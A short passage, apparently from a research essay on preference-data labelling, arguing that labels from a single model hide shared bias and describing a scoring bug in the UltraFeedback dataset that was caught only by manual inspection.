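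Using one model for every label also removes the disagreement that might expose a mistake. *BA-DPO* shows that a reward can absorb the bias all annotators share, and when one model provides every label, all of its bias is shared. A faulty scoring program has the same effect. Wu describes a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.
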